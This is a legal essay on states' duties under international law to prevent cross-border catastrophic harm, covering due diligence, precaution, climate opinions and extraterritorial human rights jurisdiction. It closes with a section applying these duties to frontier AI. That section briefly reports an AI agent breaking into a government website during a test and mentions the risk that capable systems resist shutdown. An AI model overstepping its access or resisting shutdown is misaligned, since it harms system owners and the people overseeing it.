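A government cannot escape responsibility by avoiding evidence of a risk. In 2025 the Court required states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to judge a risk, as far as their capabilities allow. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, links this standard to the vigilance expected of good government. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026) adds that states should be expected to know more as technology improves.

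After the disaster of 2015, Indonesia could hardly have claimed in 2026 that it did not foresee haze. It is harder to show that a state foresaw the harm from emissions in the distant past. Under the 2025 opinion, the point at which climate science was good enough for the duty to arise is to be decided case by case. A claim about emissions in the 1950s might fail on this point, unlike one about last year's emissions.

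### The measures that due diligence demands

The term "due diligence" has been part of international law since the nineteenth century. Penelope Ridings, who leads the Commission's current study of the subject, points to the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 in her talk *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025). Britain was neutral in the American Civil War, but its shipyards had built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*. The arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million, and held that a neutral state must take care in proportion to the risk that its failure to do so would create for the states at war.

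The modern wording of the duty comes largely from the *Pulp Mills* case, which Argentina brought against Uruguay over two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between the two countries. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The state must adopt good rules, enforce them, and supervise both public and private operators.

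In 2025 the Court set out the factors that determine the standard in a given case. Foster counts seven, and the table lists the evidence a lawyer might look for on each.

| Factor | Question to ask | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate measures | Did the state have laws, procedures and enforcement covering public bodies and private companies? | Statutes, licence conditions, inspection records, prosecutions |
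| Science and technology | Did it seek the science it needed and use readily available technology? | Warnings to ministers, research commissioned, cost of the technology |
| International rules and standards | Did it take account of current standards, binding or not? | Treaties, decisions of treaty conferences, technical guidelines |
| Capability | Did it do what its resources allowed? | Budgets, staff numbers, offers of help |
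| Precaution | Did it act on plausible signs of serious risk? | Dates of the first warning and the first measure |
| Risk assessment | Did it study the effects in advance? | The assessment, its date and its coverage of effects abroad |
| Notification and consultation | Did it inform other states and consult them in good faith? | Diplomatic notes, shared data, replies to objections |

The standard varies with a state's capability. A rich state with a developed administration must do more than a poor one, and a state that lacks the means to obtain or use scientific information may not be at fault for failing to act on it. The Court expects more of a state as its economy grows, and refused to sort states into just two groups, developed and developing. It also said that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. Foster observes that this approach allows a state's obligations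 to increase over time, and describes China's capacity to cut emissions as growing. Judge Xue disagreed with the Court, arguing that placing states on a spectrum distorts the structure of the climate treaties.

In the haze case, Indonesia could point to the size of its firefighting effort in 2026 and to the difficulty of policing remote peatland. It would also have to explain its delay in accepting its neighbours' help, because a state that pleads a lack of means has a weak case if others have offered to provide them.

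The Court described the standard for climate change as stringent because the risk is beyond scientific dispute, urgent, and shared by every state. States must therefore regulate with the aim of deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions. The Court also said that the standard should be "determined objectively", so a government cannot defend itself by saying that it sincerely thought its efforts were adequate.

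Critics have long complained that due diligence is too vague to constrain anyone. Ridings accepts that its flexibility led some to regard it as soft law, but thinks that after the recent climate opinions it can no longer be "all things to all people". She also concedes that neither the Court nor the law of the sea tribunal explained what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one.

The vagueness is a serious problem when a state has done a good deal and the dispute is about whether it should have done more. It matters much less when a state has no relevant law, employs no inspectors or has never studied the risk, because such a state fails the duty on any reading. Claimants should therefore start with complete omissions and argue about the precise level of effort later.

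### The legal status of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text that governments adopted in 1992. The UN climate convention of the same year contains a similar provision.

Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle is a binding customary rule. In 2025, the International Court of Justice treated it as a guiding principle that helps to interpret other rules and set the standard of diligence, but did not go so far as to call it a binding customary rule. The court also endorsed a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, in which the law of the sea tribunal said that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

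A lawyer who pleads only that a state breached the precautionary principle therefore takes a risk. It is safer to argue that the state breached the harm prevention rule by ignoring credible warnings. The claimant will still normally have to prove the case, since the Court held in *Pulp Mills* that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

Precaution applies only when the indications of risk are plausible and the possible damage is serious or irreversible, and Principle 15 refers to cost-effective measures. This wording does not support the common criticism that precaution would allow any speculative fear to halt any activity.

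Precaution gives less guidance when both courses of action are dangerous. Supporters of solar geoengineering could invoke it against extreme warming, and opponents against disrupted rainfall. The Court said only that states should use technologies that create further risks "with prudence and caution", which would not settle that dispute.

Under the "polluter pays" principle, polluters bear the cost of their pollution. The Court declined to apply it between states because the climate treaties do not contain it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them without a treaty. Negotiators who want such a rule will have to write it into a treaty.

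### Assessing, notifying and consulting

A state should assess how a hazardous activity might affect people and places abroad before authorising it. In *Pulp Mills* the Court held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment for an industrial activity that could do significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. In 2015 it extended the underlying principle to other kinds of activity, ruling that Costa Rica should have carried out an assessment before building a road along Nicaragua's San Juan River.

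National law determines most of an assessment's content. The Court said in 2025 that states may assess many activities that emit greenhouse gases together under a general procedure, but it expects individual assessments for particularly significant projects. Those individual assessments may include the effects of burning the fuel a project produces.

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state may have to notify and consult the states concerned. Under the Commission's 2001 articles, the state of origin sends them the available technical information and waits up to six months for a reply before it decides whether to proceed. The states then consult to seek a solution that balances their interests fairly. If the talks fail, the state of origin may still proceed, but it must take the others' interests into account and it remains responsible for preventing harm.

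*Pulp Mills* shows that a state can win a procedural claim without stopping the project it objects to. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties under a river treaty by authorising the mills without first informing the joint river commission or notifying Argentina through it. But Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had breached its substantive duties on pollution. The Court held that declaring the procedural breach was a sufficient remedy, and the mill that was already operating stayed open.

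Brunnée has criticised earlier judgments for separating procedure from substance. A state that never studies a risk can hardly be taking proper care to prevent it. In 2025 the Court described both procedure and substance as ways for a state to meet its duty of due diligence. Brunnée, writing in Völkerrechtsblog, reads this to mean that a failure to assess climate risks could breach the harm prevention rule itself. Her reading is persuasive, but a claimant who wants a project stopped would still be wise to bring evidence of the danger as well as of the missing assessment.

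### Why treaties do not displace the rule

A state that has joined a treaty on a particular danger may argue that the treaty sets out all its duties concerning that danger. Several high-emitting states argued this in the climate proceedings, relying on *lex specialis*, the maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one. They said the climate treaties were a careful compromise that customary law should not disturb.

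The argument has some merit, because governments may be less willing to negotiate limited commitments if a court can later add wider ones. But the Court rejected the argument in four steps.

1. When several rules cover the same subject, lawyers should read them as compatible wherever possible.
2. A specific rule displaces a general one only if the two actually conflict, or if the states that made the specific rule evidently meant to exclude the general one.
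3. The Court found no conflict between the climate treaties and customary law.
4. It found no intention to exclude custom either. The preambles of the climate convention and the Paris Agreement refer to other rules, and the parties could have excluded those rules if they had wished.

Custom and treaties still affect each other. The Court said that full compliance with the climate treaties in good faith suggests, but does not guarantee, that a state is substantially meeting its customary duties. A state outside the treaties may satisfy custom by cooperating in a way equivalent to a party's. If it does not cooperate in this way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet its customary obligations.

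The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026, but Foster points out that the country remains bound by customary international law. Foster also asks whether the Court meant to reverse the usual burden of proof for states outside the treaties. The Court did not clarify this in its opinion, and a respondent state would certainly contest such a reversal.

The reasoning also suggests that states drafting a treaty should say expressly if they want it to be the only source of their duties on a subject. If they want to keep the customary duty, they can avoid the argument by adding a clause that preserves it.

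### Cooperation as a duty

The harm prevention rule would achieve little against a shared danger if every state acted alone. The Court therefore paired it with a second customary duty, to cooperate in protecting the environment. It based this duty on the UN Charter, declarations states have adopted since 1970, and state practice.

States may choose how they cooperate and do not have to sign a treaty, but each must make "good faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms of collective action". For climate change, these efforts must aim at concrete targets for cutting emissions, or at a method for working out each state's contribution. A government may not present its contribution as entirely voluntary and beyond scrutiny.

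The Court added that the customary duties provide a standard for judging whether existing treaties still serve their purpose or whether states must do more. States could therefore have a duty to negotiate a better treaty even if they have all complied with a weak one. This is close to Criddle and Fox-Decent's view that states are not always free to stay out of joint arrangements. But the duty to negotiate does not require states to agree, and a state that negotiates seriously and then declines to sign may have done all that custom requires.

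Bad faith is hard to prove from a refusal alone. Better evidence would be a pattern of conduct, such as boycotting meetings, withholding data that others need, or repeatedly rejecting proposals without offering an alternative. The Court also framed the duty around protection of the environment. A lawyer applying it to another kind of danger would have to rely on the Charter's more general commitment to cooperation, or prove that a separate customary rule exists.

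### How much weight the 2025 opinion carries

Governments that dislike this advisory opinion will probably point out, correctly, that such opinions do not bind states. However, customary rules bind states whether or not a court has given an opinion about them. A government that rejects the opinion therefore has to argue that the Court misdescribed the custom, even though all the judges agreed on the opinion's conclusions. Ridings notes that many of the written statements from states were fairly close to what the Court eventually said.

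A better objection is that the Court extended the harm prevention rule to the climate mainly by relying on its own 1996 opinion, and said little about state practice, on which customary law is supposed to rest. Some large emitters had denied that the rule applied. Even so, a government lawyer would be imprudent to advise a minister that the rule does not cover the climate, because national and international courts are likely to start from the Court's account.

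Foster expects the opinion to influence litigation and policy in many countries. It also covers human rights and the consequences of a breach, including the right of uninjured states to complain. Legislators who do not want to depend on an advisory text can copy its standards into a statute, for instance by requiring ministers to consider harm abroad before licensing a hazardous project.

### What the Commission's study leaves unsettled

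In 2025 the International Law Commission decided to study due diligence across all of international law and appointed Ridings as Special Rapporteur, the member who leads the work. Her first report, which appeared in spring 2026, reviews material from the late nineteenth century onwards and identifies questions for later reports, according to an outline by the International Law Commission (2026). The Commission debated the report from 30 June to 7 July, according to its *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Daily Bulletin* (2026). The study has not yet produced draft rules. On 26 October, governments began discussing the Commission's annual report, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026).

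Several of the open questions would affect a claim about a catastrophic risk:

- **Whether due diligence is a duty or only a standard.** Courts mostly use it to judge whether a state has met some other obligation. Ridings finds that states have also treated it as an obligation in its own right, especially in the *Corfu Channel* version.
- **How much harm is enough.** Some states argued in the climate proceedings that due diligence applies even below the level of significant harm, and to more than the environment. Oyarzábal says that the Commission would have to reconcile this view with its 2001 articles.
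- **Whether environmental rules can be transferred to other fields.** Most of the detailed practice concerns the environment. Oyarzábal warns against treating it as a template for everything, and would first compare different fields to find what they have in common.
- **What a state ought to have known.** Oyarzábal wants a fuller analysis of this standard, particularly for shared risks such as climate change.

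The terms are also unsettled. Many lawyers use "no-harm rule" and "prevention principle" for the same duty. Oyarzábal suggests treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, the prevention principle as its environmental version, and due diligence as the standard for judging compliance. Until the Commission decides, anyone drafting an instrument should define these terms in the text.

### A worked case: a high-risk laboratory

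Suppose a government licenses a private laboratory to study modified influenza viruses. Its advisers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a virus will escape and start a pandemic that kills 20 million people. The expected loss is 2,000 deaths a year. The country has a sound biosafety law and inspects the laboratory annually, but it has never assessed the danger to people abroad or informed any other government.

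1. **Jurisdiction or control.** The laboratory is on the state's territory, so it does not matter that the owner is private.
2. **Risk of significant harm.** The probability is low, but the harm would be disastrous, which is enough under the 2001 articles. Because those articles cover harm to people, the claimant does not have to describe a virus as environmental damage.
3. **Knowledge.** The government had the estimate from its own advisers. If it had never asked for one, the claimant could argue that a careful government would have done so before granting the licence.
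4. **Measures.** The law and the inspections count in the state's favour. The claimant would have to identify something missing, such as a containment standard that comparable countries already apply.
5. **Procedure.** The state did not assess the effects abroad and did not notify anyone. This is the strongest part of the claim. Since a pandemic could reach every country, the government might reasonably have given notice through the World Health Organization.

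The claimant would probably win on procedure and might well lose on measures. But if the inspections had lapsed, the state would probably be in breach even if no virus had ever escaped. If the state had done everything required of it and a virus escaped anyway, it would not be in breach of this rule, however many people died.

The state's best argument would be that a less strict standard applies. The Court called the standard of diligence for climate change stringent partly because the science is beyond dispute, whereas experts might disagree widely about an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The claimant would reply that the standard also rises with the seriousness of the possible harm, and that precaution applies where the evidence is plausible but incomplete. No international court has yet decided how much diligence a state owes when the potential harm is enormous and its probability is disputed.

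## Testing for a human rights duty to people abroad

States owe each other a duty to prevent cross-border harm, so enforcing it is normally up to governments. Suppose a virus escapes from the high-risk laboratory in the last worked case and kills a teacher in a neighbouring country. Her family has no claim of its own under the harm prevention rule. Her government has a claim, but it may choose not to bring it because it relies on the other state for trade or loans.

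Human rights treaties create duties to individuals, and some let individuals complain directly to a court or an expert committee. But most of these treaties protect only people within a state's jurisdiction, meaning here the relation that must exist before the state owes a person duties under the treaty. The family would have to show that the teacher was within the other state's jurisdiction, that the state failed in a duty to protect her life, and that some court or committee can hear the complaint. Courts broadly agree about the duty to protect life but disagree sharply about jurisdiction.

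### The duty to protect life at home

The right to life forbids officials to kill unlawfully. It also obliges a state to protect people from dangers it knows or should know about. Lawyers call this duty to protect a positive obligation.

In July 2000, mudslides hit Tyrnauz, a Russian town in the Caucasus that had suffered them before, and killed eight people by the official count. The authorities had not repaired a dam that mudslides had damaged the year before, or set up observation posts to give warning. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had breached the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court gave governments wide freedom to choose their measures, especially against natural hazards, and said that it would not impose an impossible burden. It ruled against Russia because the government had done very little and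 could not justify this.

Unlike the harm prevention rule, the duty in *Budayeva* covers natural hazards, so a government could breach it by ignoring a warning of a volcanic eruption or a new disease.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court applied positive obligations to climate change. An association of more than 2,000 older women complained that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The Court found a breach of the right to private and family life, because Switzerland had set no national limit on its remaining emissions and had missed its earlier targets. It did not rule separately on the right to life.

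The claimants in both cases lived in the country they sued, so they had no difficulty with jurisdiction. Claimants abroad have relied on three competing tests: control of territory, control of the person, and control of the source of the harm.

### Control of territory

On 23 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a missile hit the state television building in Belgrade and killed 16 people. A survivor and relatives of the dead filed a complaint against 17 European members of NATO. In *Banković v. Belgium* (2001), the European Court rejected the complaint. It held that jurisdiction is primarily territorial, and that people do not come within a state's jurisdiction merely because one of its acts harms them.

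The European Court of Human Rights recognises exceptions. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), it explained that a state has jurisdiction over an area abroad if it has effective control there, through its own army or a subordinate local administration. Under this test, an occupying army would have to protect the residents of the area it held in a pandemic. The test would not cover the teacher, because the state with the laboratory does not control the place where she died.

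Control of territory is a predictable test, since governments usually know which land they hold. But it lets a state avoid human rights duties by doing harm from a distance. In *Extraterritoriality*, a chapter on climate litigation, Gibney notes that criticism of *Banković* came from both inside and outside the European Court.

### Control of the person

A state can also have jurisdiction over a person abroad without controlling the surrounding land. The leading case is *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), about six Iraqi civilians who died in 2003 while British forces were occupying the area around Basra. The Court held that because Britain had taken over responsibility for security there, it had jurisdiction over people its soldiers killed in security operations. The Court also dropped the view that a state must secure either every Convention right abroad or none, and said the rights could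 be "divided and tailored" to the situation. For example, soldiers who detain someone for an hour must treat them humanely but do not have to provide schooling.

In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the Court applied the test to the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, a Russian defector whom agents poisoned with radioactive polonium in London. The Court has said this form of jurisdiction covers specific acts of violence with "an element of proximity".

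In a catastrophe, the control-of-the-person test would cover passengers whom a state's officials confined on a quarantined ship in foreign waters, and probably someone whom its agents deliberately infected. It would not cover the teacher, because no official had any power over her. A state would therefore be responsible if its agent poisoned one person abroad, but not if its badly run laboratory infected a million. Defenders of the test can reply that a deliberate killing is a direct use of power over the victim, while an accident is not. That explains why the killing is worse, but not why human rights law should exclude the accident altogether.

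Being able to help people abroad does not by itself give a state jurisdiction over them under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *H.F. v. France* (2022), relatives of French women and children in Kurdish-run camps in Syria argued that France could bring them home. The European Court of Human Rights held that this ability did not give France jurisdiction over the complaint about their ill-treatment, although it found jurisdiction over a separate complaint about the right to enter one's own country. By the same reasoning, a European government with spare vaccines would owe no duty under the Convention to people abroad who needed them.

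### Control of the source of the harm

Under the widest test, a person abroad comes within a state's jurisdiction if the state controls the activity that harms them. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, moved towards this view in 2018 in *General Comment 36*, on the right to life. In a passage that Gibney quotes, the comment extends the duty to people outside any territory the state controls if the state's activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner".

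The Committee took a similar approach in 2021 to a 2013 shipwreck in which more than 200 migrants drowned. The boat sank in international waters where Malta was responsible for rescue, but Italian officials had taken the distress calls, and an Italian navy ship nearby was slow to respond. A majority of the Committee found that the passengers had been within Italy's jurisdiction. The teacher's family could rely on this approach, but the state would reply that a virus that reaches her through hundreds of other people does not affect her directly.

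The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, had gone further in an advisory opinion of 2017. Colombia had asked about large construction projects that might damage the Caribbean Sea. The Court reasoned as follows:

1. The state where a hazardous activity takes place controls that activity and is in a position to prevent it from harming people abroad.
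2. People abroad whose rights the activity may harm are therefore within that state's jurisdiction.
3. The state is responsible only for significant damage, and only if a causal link connects the damage to its acts or omissions.

The Court distinguished the European cases because they mostly concerned soldiers and security forces. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), it was the first international human rights court to base jurisdiction on a state's control of activities within its own territory.

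This test would cover the laboratory, a nuclear reactor near a border and, in principle, greenhouse gas emissions. It would bring the teacher within the other state's jurisdiction if her family could trace the infection. One objection is that a state might owe duties to billions of people at once, many of whom it could not identify. The idea of tailored rights partly answers this objection, because the state would owe the teacher reasonable care in supervising the laboratory but not a pension or a school place. However, tailoring would not reduce the number of people who could complain.

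### Two climate cases with opposite answers

In 2019, sixteen children, including the Swedish campaigner Greta Thunberg, complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child about emissions from Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The Committee adopted the Inter-American test in *Sacchi v. Argentina* and four parallel decisions, published in 2021. It accepted that the states controlled the sources of the emissions and that the harm to children abroad was foreseeable. But it declared the complaints inadmissible because the children had not first gone to court in the five countries.

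Six young people from Portugal made a similar argument to the European Court. Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) explains that they complained of heatwaves and wildfires, and relied on their rights to life, private life, and freedom from ill-treatment and discrimination. They brought the case against Portugal and 32 other states, and later dropped their complaint against Ukraine.

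The governments jointly argued that knowing about a danger and being able to reduce it do not create jurisdiction. They said they produced less than 15% of the world's emissions, so a ruling against all of them would leave more than 85% untouched. They also argued that if the applicants were right, a person anywhere in the world might be within the jurisdiction of every European state at once. The Dutch government added that it could not check facts about harm in Portugal.

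On 9 April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the claims against every state except Portugal for lack of jurisdiction. It conceded a good deal to the applicants. It agreed that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory, that these emissions contribute to harm abroad, and that the people harmed have no part in the emitting state's democratic process. (This last point is close to Müller's reason for extending human rights duties across borders.) But the Court gave four main reasons for refusing:

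1. Jurisdiction is a threshold question, so the gravity of a danger cannot create it.
2. The state must control the person. The applicants had proposed a test of control over a person's "Convention interests", which the Court found had no support in its earlier cases.
3. The proposed test had no clear limit. It would cover people practically anywhere and turn the Convention into "a global climate-change treaty".
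4. The refusal left no gap in protection. Portugal owed the applicants duties, and every other state could be held to account for its own share of the problem.

The claim against Portugal failed too, because the applicants had not first taken it to the Portuguese courts. A comment on Verfassungsblog called the result dismaying at first glance, but predictable from the earlier cases.

The fourth reason is the weakest. It works fairly well for climate change within Europe, because Swiss residents can sue Switzerland and any emissions cuts they win also help people in Portugal. It works much less well when the people who live near a danger are not the ones who suffer from it. If a reactor stands on a border and the wind usually blows across it to the other country, few people at home will have a strong case, and the people downwind will have no claim against the state that licensed the reactor.

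The Court left some room for such cases. It said it was deciding only about climate change, not about "more localised transboundary environmental harm". It also contrasted emissions, which come from ordinary life everywhere, with harm from specific dangerous installations. The teacher's family could use this contrast, because the laboratory is a single installation that one government licensed. But a pandemic can reach almost anyone in the world, so the Court's worry about unlimited jurisdiction would still apply. The family would probably lose, although a claim about a chemical leak into the next valley would have a better chance.

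### The American and German objections

The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has argued since 1995 that a person must meet both conditions, so the Covenant never applies outside a state's borders. The United States repeated this argument in 2017 in its comments on the draft of *General Comment 36*. The negotiating history gives the argument some support. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, the American delegate, proposed the reference to territory because the United States did not want to take on duties under the Covenant in occupied Germany, Austria and Japan.

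The main objection to this reading is that it would let a state do abroad what the Covenant forbids at home. The Human Rights Committee rejected that result in 1981, in the case of a man whom Uruguayan agents had seized in Buenos Aires. The International Court of Justice also rejected the American reading in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, and relied on that opinion again in 2025. The American argument is unlikely to succeed before an international court, but it still explains what the United States will refuse to sign.

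Germany takes a narrower position, accepting jurisdiction over people abroad when it controls the person but not when it controls only the source of the harm. It told the Committee in 2005 that its police and soldiers ensure Covenant rights to people abroad who are subject to its jurisdiction, for instance on peace missions. But it objected to jurisdiction in the *Sacchi* proceedings and was one of the respondents in *Duarte Agostinho*.

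The German position is easier to defend, because it fits the European cases and does not leave a state's agents free to mistreat people abroad. Its defenders still have to explain why control over a prisoner creates human rights duties and control over a factory does not. The usual answer is that human rights govern the relation between a public authority and the people subject to it, and a factory's smoke does not subject anyone to authority. This argument resembles Nagel's about equality, and neither justifies endangering foreigners' lives.

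### The advisory opinions of 2025

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied its 2017 test to the climate in *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), which Chile and Colombia had requested. ELAW, a network of environmental lawyers, quotes the court as saying that climate damage is "by definition, transboundary damage". On this view, if emissions from one state cause damage that violates the rights of people abroad, those people are within that state's jurisdiction.

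The opinion is claimants' strongest authority, but it does not cover two of the region's largest emitters. The United States signed the American Convention but never ratified it, and Canada never joined. Even in states that have joined, claimants would still have to prove that a particular state's failures caused their own losses.

The International Court of Justice was more cautious in its July 2025 opinion. It found that climate change may impair the rights to life, health, privacy and an adequate standard of living, and that a healthy environment is essential to other human rights. Most governments and organisations that addressed the point agreed that human rights law imposes duties concerning the climate, though some denied it. The Court confirmed that human rights treaties can apply where a state exercises jurisdiction abroad, but it did not decide whether emissions count as exercising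 jurisdiction. Lavaud (2025), in *ICJ Issues Landmark Opinion On Climate Change*, reads the opinion as leaving the answer to the terms of each treaty and the facts.

Jamali (2026), in *Caution and Silence*, gives the example of a State A that fails to regulate its fossil fuel industry, after which rising seas displace people in State B. The Court's opinion does not settle whether A owes those people any human rights duties. Jamali criticises the Court for ignoring the split between the European and Inter-American courts, but also sees a possible basis for duties to people abroad in its remark that human rights treaties and customary law have distinct scopes. Customary duties regulate activities and their effects, so they can apply across borders where the treaties cannot.

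Jamali's argument is sound on custom, but it does not help individuals much. Jamali accepts that the customary duties come from environmental and general international law, not human rights law, and that states enforce them against one another. A lawyer who cites the 2025 opinion as proof of a human rights duty to people abroad therefore overstates the opinion.

Claimants can sometimes protect people abroad indirectly. According to Jamali, the European Court accepted in *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* (2025) that a state must assess the climate effects of the fossil fuels it exports, and acknowledged that people beyond its borders may feel those effects. The duty is only procedural, but a resident of the exporting state can enforce it without proving jurisdiction over anyone abroad.

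### Developments in 2026 and the African Court

On 20 May 2026, the UN General Assembly voted by 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to back the International Court's opinion. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those that voted against it (allAfrica, 2026). The UN Secretary-General said the resolution made clear that states must protect their own people, a duty that few dispute.

The next important opinion will probably come from the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. In May 2025, the Pan African Lawyers Union and others asked the court for an opinion on states' climate duties. By November 2026 it had received 117 contributions from states and organisations, and it expects to answer in 2027, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026).

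The African Court has more freedom than the European Court to recognise duties to people abroad, because the African Charter has no clause limiting its protection to people within a state's jurisdiction. The African Commission, which also oversees the Charter, said in 2015 that a state may owe duties to people abroad if it could reasonably foresee that its conduct would unlawfully kill them. Verfassungsblog's *Anticipating a Climate Moment in Arusha* (2026) suggests that the Court could allow claims about cross-border climate harm.

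Even a bold opinion would have limited reach. The Charter binds only African states, which have contributed little to climate change. Jamali adds that individuals in only nine countries can apply to the Court. The opinion's reasoning could still influence other courts, and it might matter more directly for a danger that began in Africa, such as an outbreak that a government concealed from its neighbours.

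### How much weight the Maastricht Principles carry

Campaigners often cite the Maastricht Principles, which about 40 experts in international law and human rights adopted in September 2011. Maastricht University and the International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organisation, convened the experts. The Principles cover economic, social and cultural rights, such as health, food and housing. The main treaty on those rights has no jurisdiction clause and refers to international assistance and cooperation, so it gives the experts a better starting point than the European Convention would.

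The Principles give a state duties in three situations:

- it has authority or effective control, whether or not it acquired this lawfully;
- its acts or omissions have foreseeable effects on people's rights, at home or abroad;
- it is in a position to exercise decisive influence, or to take measures that would help to realise rights abroad.

Under them, states must also avoid conduct that creates a real risk to these rights abroad, even when its effects are uncertain. This is their most useful provision for global catastrophic risks.

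No government has adopted the Principles, and they are not binding. The statute of the International Court of Justice allows judges to use expert writing only as a subsidiary means of finding the law. The experts presented their text as a restatement of existing law, but some parts have much more support than others. Courts widely accept duties that follow from effective control. The Inter-American Court and several UN committees also support duties based on foreseeable effects. The European Court refused to accept such duties in *Duarte Agostinho*, although a consortium of scholars and organisations that promotes extraterritorial obligations had intervened in the case.

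Duties based on influence or capacity have the least support. Gibney describes how Paul Hunt, then the UN's expert on the right to health, asked Swedish officials whether the treaty legally obliged Sweden to give foreign aid. The officials would not accept that it did, although Sweden is one of the most generous donors per head. Hunt replied that without a legal duty, all such aid would be a matter of charity.

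A lawyer who cites the Principles as authority for a duty should therefore also cite a ruling that supports the same point. Legislators are freer to use them, for instance by writing the foreseeable-effects test into a statute.

### Choosing where to complain

A claimant abroad should normally start in the courts of the state where the danger arose. The children in *Sacchi* lost because they had not done so, and international bodies seldom excuse this just because a claim is new or may not succeed. National courts may at least hear the case, as Germany's constitutional court did in 2021 for complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal, although it rejected their claims.

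Suing there can also bring some protection under the European Convention. Other relatives of people who died in the 1999 Belgrade bombing sued in Italy, and the European Court held that Italy had to give them a fair hearing, even though the bombing itself fell outside the Convention under *Banković*. If prosecutors open an investigation into deaths abroad, the victims' families may also be able to insist that it be effective. The teacher's family might obtain the laboratory's records this way without establishing a duty to protect her life.

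The claimant also needs a body that can hear the complaint. Individuals may complain to the Human Rights Committee only about states that have joined a separate protocol to the Covenant, and the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Indonesia have not. Asia has no regional human rights court. The table covers only claimants who have already tried the national courts where the procedure requires it.

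| Claimant's position | Forum | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the European state that failed to act | European Court | Within jurisdiction; the dispute will be about the measures taken |
| Lives in an area abroad that a European state occupies | European Court | Within jurisdiction |
| Lives abroad and suffers from a European state's emissions | European Court | Outside jurisdiction |
| Lives abroad and suffers from an accident at one site in Europe | European Court | Undecided; better prospects if the harm is local |
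| Lives abroad and suffers from an activity in a state that has joined the American Convention | Inter-American Commission, then the Court if the state accepts its authority | Probably within jurisdiction if the claimant proves a causal link |
| Is a child abroad, and the source state accepts complaints | Committee on the Rights of the Child | Probably within jurisdiction; the Committee's views are not binding |
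| Faces a direct and foreseeable threat to life from a state that accepts complaints | Human Rights Committee | Arguably within jurisdiction; the Committee's views are not binding |
| Suffers in one African state from an activity in another | African Court, if the source state allows individual claims | Undecided; opinion due in 2027 |
| Lives in Singapore and breathes smoke from Indonesia | No international human rights court | Depends on Singapore's government making a claim under customary law |

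## Applying the tests to advanced AI

No treaty requires states to control the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If a government already owes people abroad a duty to regulate the companies that build these models, the duty must come from customary law or human rights law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that existing law contains such a duty.

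Governments had a practical reason to consider the question in 2026. In June, an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website during an internal test. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching websites and running programs, without a person approving each one.)

### The argument for an existing duty

Druzin and colleagues observe that current AI rules deal with matters such as consumer safety, privacy and discrimination. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses outright, but neither the Act nor the Council of Europe's convention directly addresses the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. They argue that international law already fills this gap:

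1. Advanced AI carries a risk of human extinction that is greater than zero, although scientists disagree about its size.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so this disagreement does not excuse inaction.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave threats, including uncertain ones.
4. The obligation extends to people abroad when the threat comes from the state's territory.
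5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI now, whether public bodies or private companies carry it out.

If the argument succeeds, a state could already be in breach without having signed anything about AI. Druzin and colleagues rely on human rights law partly because many human rights bodies can already hear complaints, whereas it may be hard to find a court with the power to hear a claim based on precaution alone.

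### How improbable a foreseeable risk can be

The claim about extinction risk is easy to accept but proves little, because almost any new technology has some chance of causing a disaster. Druzin and colleagues support it with two unsolved technical problems. Engineers might be unable to shut down a system more capable than they are, and they do not know how to specify goals so that a system never pursues them in harmful ways. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These opinions are evidence of what a government should have known, although they do not establish a probability.

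Courts and expert bodies require more than a non-zero probability of harm. The law of the sea tribunal refers to "plausible indications" of risk, and the UN Human Rights Committee to "reasonably foreseeable threats". In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection from a violent individual, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues reply that this strict standard suits threats to particular people. The Court has been more demanding of governments that permit dangerous activities, such as operating a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes.

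Their use of *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) is less convincing. The Human Rights Committee considered a threat to Torres Strait islanders from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years in the future, so a danger does not have to be imminent. But the Committee found that Australia had breached other rights but not the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islanders. A government that hosts AI developers could make the same argument about a danger that is years away.

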